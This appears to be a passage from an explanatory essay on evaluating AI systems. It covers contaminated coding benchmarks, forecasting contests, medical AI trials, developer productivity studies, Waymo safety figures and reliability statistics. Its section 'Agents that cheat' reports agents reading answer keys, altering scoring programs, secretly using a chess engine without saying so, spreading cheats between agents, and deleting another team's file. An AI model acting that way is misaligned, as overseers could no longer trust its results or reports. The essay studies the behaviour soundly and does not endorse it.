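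OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the test's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that automated checks followed by a researcher's review found 200 of the tasks broken, while engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% are broken.

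The best program's score of 80.3% means it passed about 587 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, only 531 are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. By the engineers' count, it passed at least 105. Such passes are poor evidence of skill, because some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete repair would pass, and in others the program may have guessed or remembered an unstated detail.

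Describing both benchmarks as measures of software engineering overstates what they test. OpenAI points out that people on public projects wrote the task descriptions for colleagues who would discuss them at length, and the tests checked one particular change. Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks for this weakness, a lack of construct validity. SQuAD had it too, since systems could often answer by matching words without understanding the text, and keeping the questions secret would not have fixed that.

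### Agents that cheat

An AI agent that can run programs and open files can also get a good score by finding the answer key, altering the scoring program or satisfying the check without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for a related problem, when an agent solves a task with information it was not supposed to have. This contamination happens during the test, so keeping the questions out of the training material does not prevent it.

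The most systematic recent measurements come from the security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports more of the tracker's results, including 4.1% each for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

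The differences between the top and bottom are much too large to be due to chance. Smaller ones may be due to chance, because the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which protects them from contamination but makes its judgments hard for outsiders to check. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it says it pays for the public ones itself.

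What counts as cheating is sometimes debatable. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a strong program, with instructions saying the test would measure "your ability". The model secretly used a chess engine in all 20 runs, winning 19 games and drawing one. After Hoang added a definition of the model's ability as its own thinking, it used the engine in none of five runs and lost all five. Five runs are too few to rule out occasional engine use, but the change from 20 out of 20 is large.

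Arguably, the model should have mentioned the engine in either case, since a person who won that way and kept quiet would be cheating by most standards. Both results can be right, because the original test showed that the model would use an engine without clear permission and not report it, and the second showed that a clear rule stopped this. The 19 wins are not evidence of how well the model plays chess.

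Other agents' behaviour also affects how often an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents knew that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

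A model's cheating rate therefore depends on the instructions, the checks and what the other agents are doing, so an assessor cannot copy a single rate from a table. A hospital that runs several agents together could see much more cheating than an assessor would expect from tests of one agent.

Measured rates of cheating may also leave out some cases. Evaluators mostly rely on people or other AI models to spot cheating in long records of what an agent did, and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both can be unreliable. Efroni plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent has used one. The program catches every use of a planted loophole but may miss a trick nobody thought of. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor that it checked against known examples, and treats its counts as lower bounds for the same reason.

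Cheating makes a score harder to trust than ordinary measurement error does, because it increases with the ability the score is supposed to measure. In 2018, a program that could not find the answer key had to answer without it. Evaluators now have to read the records of successful runs as well as failed ones, or use questions that have no answer key to find.

### Questions whose answers do not exist yet

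First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) used ten mathematics research problems that people had solved but whose solutions they had not published, so no AI system could have trained on the answers. In October 2026, five systems each had one attempt at every problem, and about 30 experts refereed the proofs double blind. However, ten problems are very few, each needs expert judges, and the set cannot be used for another contest once the solutions are public.

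Forecasting contests guard even better against leaked answers. Nobody knows the answer when a forecaster commits to a probability, so a model can't have memorised it and there is no answer file to steal. A typical question is how many cars Tesla will deliver in the next quarter. The organisers only have to wait for the result, and they can write new questions every season.

Even this design can measure the wrong thing. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI models with superforecasters using the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and an 80% forecast for an event that happens scores 0.04. In October 2025 the leading models were ahead of the median member of the public, but GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 against the superforecasters'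 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap had probably closed.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objected that some questions came with the current betting-market price, which is already a good forecast. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 had done worse than the price they were given, and none had clearly beaten it once he allowed for the number of comparisons. If all 527 were exactly as good as the price, about 26 would pass an ordinary 5% test by luck. A program that copied the price would have ranked very high. On these questions, a tie between models and superforecasters may mean only that both stayed close to the market.

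Metaculus compares bots with a team of ten professional forecasters on the same questions. Its score is 0 when the two sides do equally well and negative when the professionals do better. It is based on logarithms, so a score of −20 means that on a typical yes-or-no question the bots gave the actual outcome about 82% of the probability that the professionals gave it. For the team of the ten best bots, Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports these scores:

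| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots did not gain on the professionals in the first four seasons, but then closed nearly the whole gap within a year. This is some of the best evidence available that AI systems have caught up with skilled people at a difficult task, because leaked answers cannot explain the result and the bots were compared with professionals working on the same questions.

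The result does not prove that the two sides are equal. Wilson reports a *p*-value of 0.935, which means that if the two sides were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points would turn up by chance 93.5% of the time. The same figures imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so either the professionals or the bots could really be about six points better. Microsoft's claim about translation was also based on a finding of no significant difference, and in both cases that finding is weaker than the word "parity" suggests.

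The result also depends on which bots one counts. A team of all 274 scored −12.08, so a customer who picked a bot at random would probably get much worse forecasts than the professionals'. Some of the top ten bots may owe their place partly to luck. Among individuals in the summer season, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

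## Trials and records of systems in use

The forecasting contests show that bots can match skilled people on questions nobody has answered yet, but they don't show whether anyone makes better decisions as a result. Researchers can find out with a trial, which compares what happens with and without a system, or by keeping records once people use it.

### Claims of parity with doctors

In 2020 the BMJ published a review by Myura Nagendran and colleagues of 81 non-randomised studies that compared deep learning programs with clinicians at reading medical images. The abstracts of 61 studies said that the program did at least as well as the clinicians. Only nine studies were prospective, meaning that the researchers planned the comparison before collecting patients' images, and only six took place in a working clinic. The typical study compared the program with four experts. Just 31 of the 81 papers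 said that prospective studies or trials were still needed. The review also found ten randomised trials, two of which had published results.

Comparison groups may have grown since then. *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making* reviewed 56 cancer programs that researchers had tested on outside data. It found an average of 12 clinicians per program, but the number ranged from 1 to 109, so a few large groups may have raised the average. Most of these studies assessed a program's usefulness by comparing it with clinicians, which measures how well the program performs but not whether patients do better when their doctor has it.

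### Sepsis alerts and eye screening

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and patients are more likely to die the longer treatment is delayed. Epic, whose record-keeping software many American hospitals use, sells a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis throughout their stay and alerts staff when the risk is high. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis above one without it, so random guessing would give 0.5.

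Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the model in 2021, after hundreds of hospitals had installed it. They measured an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays. The model raised alerts in 6,971 of those stays, and about seven in eight alerts were false. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests of this version.

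Some of that spread may come from which scores researchers count. If they take each patient's highest score from the whole stay, they credit the model with high scores that came after a doctor suspected sepsis and ordered tests. When another Michigan group counted only the scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, the model did little better than chance.

The first version used the same fixed weights in every hospital. The second, released in November 2022, learns from each hospital's own records, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* evaluated it over 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. This is much better, but the model still produced many false alarms, because most hospital patients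 don't have sepsis. The results also varied so much between hospitals that the study recommends each one run its own check.

Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina had matched specialists on stored images. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google watched nurses use it in 11 clinics in Thailand and published their findings in 2020. Some nurses took the photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. In the first six months the program rejected 21% of 1,838 images because their quality was too low, and the clinics had to send those patients to a specialist elsewhere, who might be hours away. Slow internet connections also made patients wait longer.

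The refusals were a safety feature, and the program was accurate on the images it accepted. In a prospective study at nine Thai clinics, published by Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues in 2022, it found 91% of sight-threatening cases. Retina specialists who read the same photographs found 85%, with about the same rate of false alarms. The program therefore stayed accurate in the clinics, though it often lost its speed and convenience.

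### Chatbots and the public

Language models now get nearly perfect marks on medical licensing exams, and many people use them to decide whether to see a doctor. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

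The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge. They also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
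| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the people with chatbots at naming a relevant condition, and about as well at choosing what to do.

Transcripts show why the models' knowledge often did not reach users' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, partly because users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message lacked necessary information. Users then had to choose among the models' suggestions, only 34% of which were correct. Roughly half of the users whose chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition did not include one in their answer. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in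 a dark room.

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants could have predicted this. They first tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. They then replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real participants' results.

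The participants were not ill, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully, or panic. The three models are at least two generations old, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing symptoms, so 34.5% is not a reliable estimate of the success rate of today's chatbots. It is more worrying that the exam questions did not predict the results with users, because developers still use exam scores to show that a new model is ready to give medical advice.

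Doctors don't automatically do better with help from AI. Bean and colleagues cite one study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with an AI program than without it, and worse than the program did alone.

### Mammography in Sweden

In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray). Most show no cancer, and radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 Swedish women to this standard double reading or to reading with AI support. The software scored each examination for risk, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. One radiologist read the low- and intermediate-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, aided by the software's findings.

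An early analysis covered the first 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women and those without it found 5.1. The difference was just short of statistical significance, and the researchers claimed only that detection had not got worse. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, gives the later figures as 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, or 29% more cancers with AI. The radiologists with AI also had 44% less reading to do and did not raise significantly more false alarms.

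Some tumours would never have caused trouble, so finding more cancers is not always good. A more rigorous measure is the number of interval cancers, which appear between screenings and include those that screening missed. The AI group had 12% fewer. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI support was not appreciably worse than two radiologists. Of all the cancers that had appeared by the end of follow-up, the share caught at screening was 6.7 percentage points higher in the AI group. The trial has not shown that AI support reduces deaths.

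The same position paper reports that two large non-randomised studies found increases in detection of 17% and 18%, so the result is probably not specific to Sweden. *Augmentation or erosion?* rates breast screening and colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on live video, as the areas with the strongest evidence that AI helps doctors. In both, the software marks something that a doctor can examine straight away.

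### Programmers with AI

The best-known figure for AI in programming comes from an exercise in which 95 developers wrote a small web server. Those with GitHub's Copilot, an AI assistant, finished 55% faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the field, notes that GitHub's own researchers ran the exercise and that the largest peer-reviewed field experiment found roughly half that gain.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, ran a stricter test between February and June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on large, well-known public projects. The developers listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, of about two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The equivalent of a coin flip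 then decided whether they could use AI for it. The effect was

(average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a value of −0.5 would mean that AI halved the time.

| Who estimated the effect | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists, in advance | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, in advance | 24% less |
| The developers, afterwards | 20% less |
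| Measured result | 19% more |

In a trial by Becker and colleagues, a task that would have taken a developer 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, but the developer thought it had taken 80. The developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help, and they rejected more than half of the AI's suggestions after spending time reading them. The trial had only 16 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% slower. Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would also slow people down.

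METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then AI agents could carry out whole tasks, and METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the original group and 4% less for the new one. The margins of error for both estimates include no change. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to their reluctance.

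The first trial may have had some of this bias too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. He could believe that AI had slowed him down in early 2025, but found this much harder to believe about the models released a few months later.

Newer evidence mostly points to a gain. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft between January and April 2026. They estimate that engineers who took up coding agents completed about 24% more pull requests (sets of changes accepted into a project's code) than they would have otherwise. The engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% is the additional gain from agents. Engineers chose whether to use the agents, so the estimate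 depends on how well the researchers allowed for other differences. Microsoft also sells one of the two products studied. Developers can raise the count by splitting work into smaller pieces, and the researchers accept that the count does not measure value.

The Remote Labor Index tests models outside programming by giving them paid freelance projects with the client's original brief and files. A project counts as a success if the model's result is judged at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects in July 2026, compared with 4.2% for Opus 4.6, the best earlier model in its comparison.

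The 19% slowdown is therefore out of date as a description of AI tools. It was a fair measurement of early 2025, but a company that cites it today as a reason not to use coding agents is making the mistake Bar-Hillel made with translation. Nobody has a reliable figure to replace it. Users of AI tools surveyed by METR (2026) typically reported working three times as fast, but estimated that the value of their work had increased 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of value. Developers in that trial believed they were 20% faster when they were 19% slower, so it seems wise to discount self-reports, but we can't infer from the trial how large the discount should be with different tools.

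### Code that passes the tests

At the time of the first METR trial, leading models solved about half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which seemed high. To find out how far a pass could be trusted, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark to review 296 pieces of AI-written code as they normally would. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each piece.

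Maintainers can be strict, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore counted a 68% approval rate as 100%, so a model with a 34% rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI code that had passed the automatic tests. On average, the models' adjusted scores were 24 percentage points below their benchmark scores.

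Some rejections were for poor style, but in other cases the code broke something else or failed to fix the original fault. The models had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. Even for the models tested, reading a score of 60% as "fixes 60% of real bugs without help" was far from accurate.

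### Driverless taxis

In October 2015 a Google car with no driver carried a blind man through Austin, Texas. Nissan had already said in 2013 that it would sell self-driving cars by 2020. In 2018 Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, planned to add up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years, enough for a million trips a day. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

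Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in 2025, in a few cars with an employee on board. Huxiu's list of late and missed promises includes these, but the technology did arrive. Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, either carrying passengers or on the way to pick them up.

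| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Anyone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance. Waymo's count includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

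The comparison group is all passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo takes their crashes from police records, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. It counts the vehicles involved rather than the crashes, because a collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the comparison group's count, while a collision with a Waymo usually adds only one to Waymo's.

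People often don't report minor crashes to the police, while Waymo has to tell the federal regulator about nearly every contact. Waymo therefore raises the human rate, assuming that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's cars would still have 74% fewer crashes with injuries. Waymo does not adjust the figures for airbags and serious injuries in this way.

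The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. It's the right standard for judging Waymo's effect on a city's road safety, but a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober taxi driver would want a different one. Waymo says there is no public data for comparing its cars with taxis. It also can't adjust for the time of day, and none of its cities gets much snow. Analysts also caution that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

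Waymo compiled these figures itself, but it publishes the underlying data, and independent journal reviewers have examined its methods. The known flaws in the comparison are too small to explain a drop of more than 80%. This is the best-supported claim so far that a machine does a dangerous everyday job more safely than people, though it applies only to the streets where Waymo drives.

### What the crash rates leave out

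Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, also published favourable crash figures for its first million driverless miles. In October 2023 another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the service in 2024. A human driver would have known that somebody was under the car, but nobody could have told from Cruise's average crash rate that its software might fail to detect this.

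Waymo has had a less serious problem with school buses. American drivers must stop when a bus puts out its stop sign to let children off, but Waymo's cars drove past stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin. In December 2025 the company issued a recall for software that it had already corrected. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that the regulator opened an inquiry on 6 November 2026, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the correction had worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the correction was in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The later incidents show that the problem continued, but they don't prove that the cars pass stopped buses more often, because Waymo's fleet has grown and nearly a year has passed since the recall.

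Waymo mentioned no collisions in its recall filing, so none of these incidents appears in the crash rates. A similar incident would be counted if the car hit a child stepping out from behind a bus.

### Hurricane forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center issues official forecasts of each storm's path and strength. Google DeepMind has a model, trained on past weather, that predicts both. In the 2025 season, AI models predicted Atlantic storms' paths more accurately than the official forecast at nearly every forecast range, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

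DeepMind's hurricane model has kept its lead. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, compares forecast errors in the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific up to 6 September 2026. At five days, DeepMind's position errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's. If the official forecast were off by 200 miles, one 30% better would be off by 140, which could spare a town an unnecessary evacuation. WGCU's *Hurricane model developed by Google boosted with artificial intelligence showing promise* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are about as accurate as the best existing two-day ones.

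DeepMind's forecasts of storm strength were only as accurate as the official forecast, and an older method that blends several models and corrects their known biases was more accurate than both. The European weather centre's AI model forecast storms' paths in 2025 about as well as DeepMind's, but its forecasts of their strength were worse than assuming an average storm. A forecaster who trusted its strength forecasts because its path forecasts were so good could have badly underestimated a hurricane.

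Forecasters still make forecasts steadier, a benefit that the average error doesn't measure. The computer models can move a storm's predicted path back and forth every six hours, which makes it hard to plan an evacuation, so the Hurricane Center changes its forecast gradually and accepts some loss of accuracy. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest errors overall but jumped about much more. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center who compiled the comparison, thought the official forecast had settled on the storm's path sooner.

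### Why some results carried over

The hurricane model was unusually easy to move into use because it was tested on nearly the same task it was used for. Forecasters use its prediction of where a storm will be, and it is scored by the distance between that prediction and where the storm went. Every season also brings new storms that could not have been in the training data. National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* describes how the Hurricane Center tried out the models and checked their forecasts during the 2025 season. The center also kept people between the model and the public.

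MASAI worked for similar reasons. The software read the kind of image it had been built for, the clinics already knew how to take those images, and a radiologist looked at every one. The trial also tested the software and radiologists together, as they would work in the clinics. Waymo instead narrowed the job until its system could do it, starting in a sunny suburb with wide streets and adding other cities over several years.

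In the disappointing cases, the test had usually supplied something that users later had to provide. Bean's doctors wrote complete descriptions of the symptoms, but real users often left some out. Google's retinal program was tested on sharp photographs but received less clear ones in Thailand. SWE-bench's automatic tests accepted code that a maintainer would have sent back, and some evaluations of the sepsis model counted scores produced after doctors already suspected sepsis. An assessor can look for such gaps before any trial by listing everything the test provided, from clean data to expert help, and finding out who will provide it in use.

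This explanation was made after the fact and rests on a handful of famous cases, so it might not predict the next one. Developers also tend to pay for trials of the systems they are most confident in, so trials probably make AI look better than they would if they covered every product on the market. Systems that disappoint at first can also improve. Epic's second sepsis model beat its first, and coding agents seem to have gone from slowing programmers down to speeding them up within about a year.

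### What trials miss

That pace is a problem for trials. MASAI enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its results on interval cancers in 2026, because the researchers had to wait two years after each screening to see which cancers appeared. The three chatbots in Bean's study were already obsolete when it came out. Hospitals have to decide whether a result for an old version applies to the one on sale. The maker's assurance that the new version scores higher on a benchmark is weak evidence when benchmark scores did not predict how the old one did with patients. Waymo's mileage also combines many versions of its software, and the latest may have driven only a small part of the total.

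METR found that popular tools are also hard to test in trials, because people stop agreeing to work without them. A trial that loses its most enthusiastic users no longer measures the effect on the people who benefit most.

Short trials also miss changes in the people who use a system. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026), in *(Im)Paired Programming*, randomly assigned 54 computer science students to build a small web game with either an agent that edited their code or a chatbot that gave only general hints. The students with the agent finished faster and more accurately. They then did much worse on questions about their own code, and lost most of their lead when they had to extend it without the agent. They still preferred the agent. At four Polish clinics, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28% of colonoscopies done without AI before the clinics introduced AI for other examinations,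 and in 22% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may have contributed, but a trial that measured only the students' first task, or only the clinics' examinations with AI, would have reported a success.

Rare failures are the hardest to catch. About half the women in MASAI had AI-supported screening, so a fault that harmed one woman in 100,000 would probably have shown up once or not at all. The researchers would have had trouble telling a single case from bad luck.

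## What a finite number of tests can establish

Radiologists in the MASAI trial used AI to read the mammograms of about 53,000 women. Even if the software had not caused a particular harm in any of these women, the true rate of that harm could still be about one in 18,000, because a harm that rare has a one in twenty chance of not occurring in a trial of this size. The same calculation applies to any run of tests without a failure.

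### Tests without a failure

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails one test. It passes with probability 1 − *p*, so if the tests are independent, it passes *N* in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Statisticians conventionally rule out any value of *p* that gives the observed run less than a 5% chance. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), or about 3/*N*

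The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Tests in a row without a failure | Upper bound on the failure probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3 million | one in a million |
| 3 billion | one in a billion |

Any failure during the tests raises the number needed. Supporting a claim of one failure in a million takes about 3 million tests if none fail, 4.7 million if one fails and 6.3 million if two fail.

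Establishing the right answer for every test case is often a bigger problem than computing time. A program that reads an X-ray in a tenth of a second could get through 3 million in three and a half days, but a radiologist who spent one minute labelling each image would need 50,000 hours, or nearly thirty working years.

### Error bars on benchmark scores

Most systems make some mistakes on a benchmark, and the usual measure of uncertainty is then the standard error. For a score *s* on *N* independent questions, it is

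√(*s*(1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

and the 95% margin of error is about twice that. The invented X-ray program scored 95% on 400 images, so its margin is about two points either way.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains to language-model researchers how to calculate and report such margins. It recommends allowing for questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Suppose the 400 X-rays were four each from 100 patients, and the program got each patient's images either all right or all wrong. The test would then contain only 100 independent results, and the margin would double to about four points.

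Miller also recommends comparing two models question by question. Suppose one X-ray program reads 380 of 400 images correctly and another reads 370 of a different 400 correctly. The gap of 2.5 points has a margin of error of 3.4 points, so it could easily be luck. If both programs had instead read the same 400 images, and the second had missed the same 20 as the first and ten more, they would disagree on only those ten. If the programs were equally good, all ten disagreements would favour the same one only about once in 500 times.

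The margin of error also depends on whether a claim is about what NIST calls benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy covers only the questions in the test, so the only uncertainty is that a model may answer differently from one run to the next. Generalized accuracy covers similar questions too, so its margin is usually wider because it also includes the uncertainty from which questions the test's makers happened to choose.

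When *s* is 1, the formula for the standard error gives zero, which would wrongly imply that a system with 20 right answers out of 20 never fails. The calculation for clean runs gives an upper bound of 14% on the failure rate. Error bars also don't account for test questions that leaked into the training data or for mistakes in the answer key.

### Predicting the next hours from the last ones

Operators usually want to know how likely a system is to run for another *t* hours without failing if it has already run for *n*. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) answered this with Bayesian statistics, which gives each possible failure rate a weight before the test (the prior) and adjusts the weights afterwards.

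1. If the failure rate is *λ* per hour, the chance of running *t* hours without failure is *e*^(−*λt*).
2. Before the test, give every value of *λ* the same weight. This is a flat prior.
3. After *n* hours without failure, multiply each weight by the chance of that result, *e*^(−*λn*). High failure rates lose nearly all their weight.
4. Average the chance of *t* more hours over the new weights. The area under the curve *e*^(−*λn*) is 1/*n*, and the area under *e*^(−*λ*(*n*+*t*)) is 1/(*n* + *t*). Dividing the second by the first gives

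*n* ÷ (*n* + *t*)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, and one chance in eleven of running for another 10,000. For a 95% chance, the test has to last 19 times as long as the period it is meant to cover.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that a flat prior is "rather unrealistic", so they also consider an observer with definite beliefs. A short test can't justify great confidence unless this observer already had most of it. The observer wants at least a 50% chance that a system will run for a million hours without failing, and sees it run for 1,000 without failing. In one of their examples, the observer reaches 50% after starting at 46%.

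### Aircraft hours and car miles

The aviation target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But under a flat prior, to have an even chance of running a billion hours without failure, a system must first run that long without failure in testing, which would take about 114,000 years. In the same year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take 1.14 million years on average to produce a failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

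Repairing faults as they appear helps less over time, because the frequent ones appear first. Butler and Finelli looked at six experimental programs in which each repair cut the failure probability by a roughly constant factor. If that pattern continued, the last fault engineers had to remove to reach the aviation target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. The extrapolation is enormous, but real software does contain very rare faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

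*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, did the calculation for self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/*N* rule a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) quotes RAND's figure for the distance needed to show a 20% improvement, but criticises the statistical approximation behind it.

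| What the test should establish, with 95% confidence | Miles | Time for 100 cars driving non-stop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers, if nobody dies in the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Death rate lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 5 billion | about 230 years |
| The death rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years |

The second figure is so large because the difference in deaths is small compared with chance variation. Over 5 billion miles, one would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and 44 with the safer cars. At that mileage, a gap smaller than about ten could easily be due to chance.

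Kalra (2016) calculates in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that a larger fleet of 10,000 cars could drive the 275 million miles in six weeks, and concludes that widespread deployment will be the true test. But the public would then be sharing the road with 10,000 cars that nobody had shown to be safe. Waymo's driverless cars had driven nearly 275 million miles by mid-2026, but with many versions of the software.

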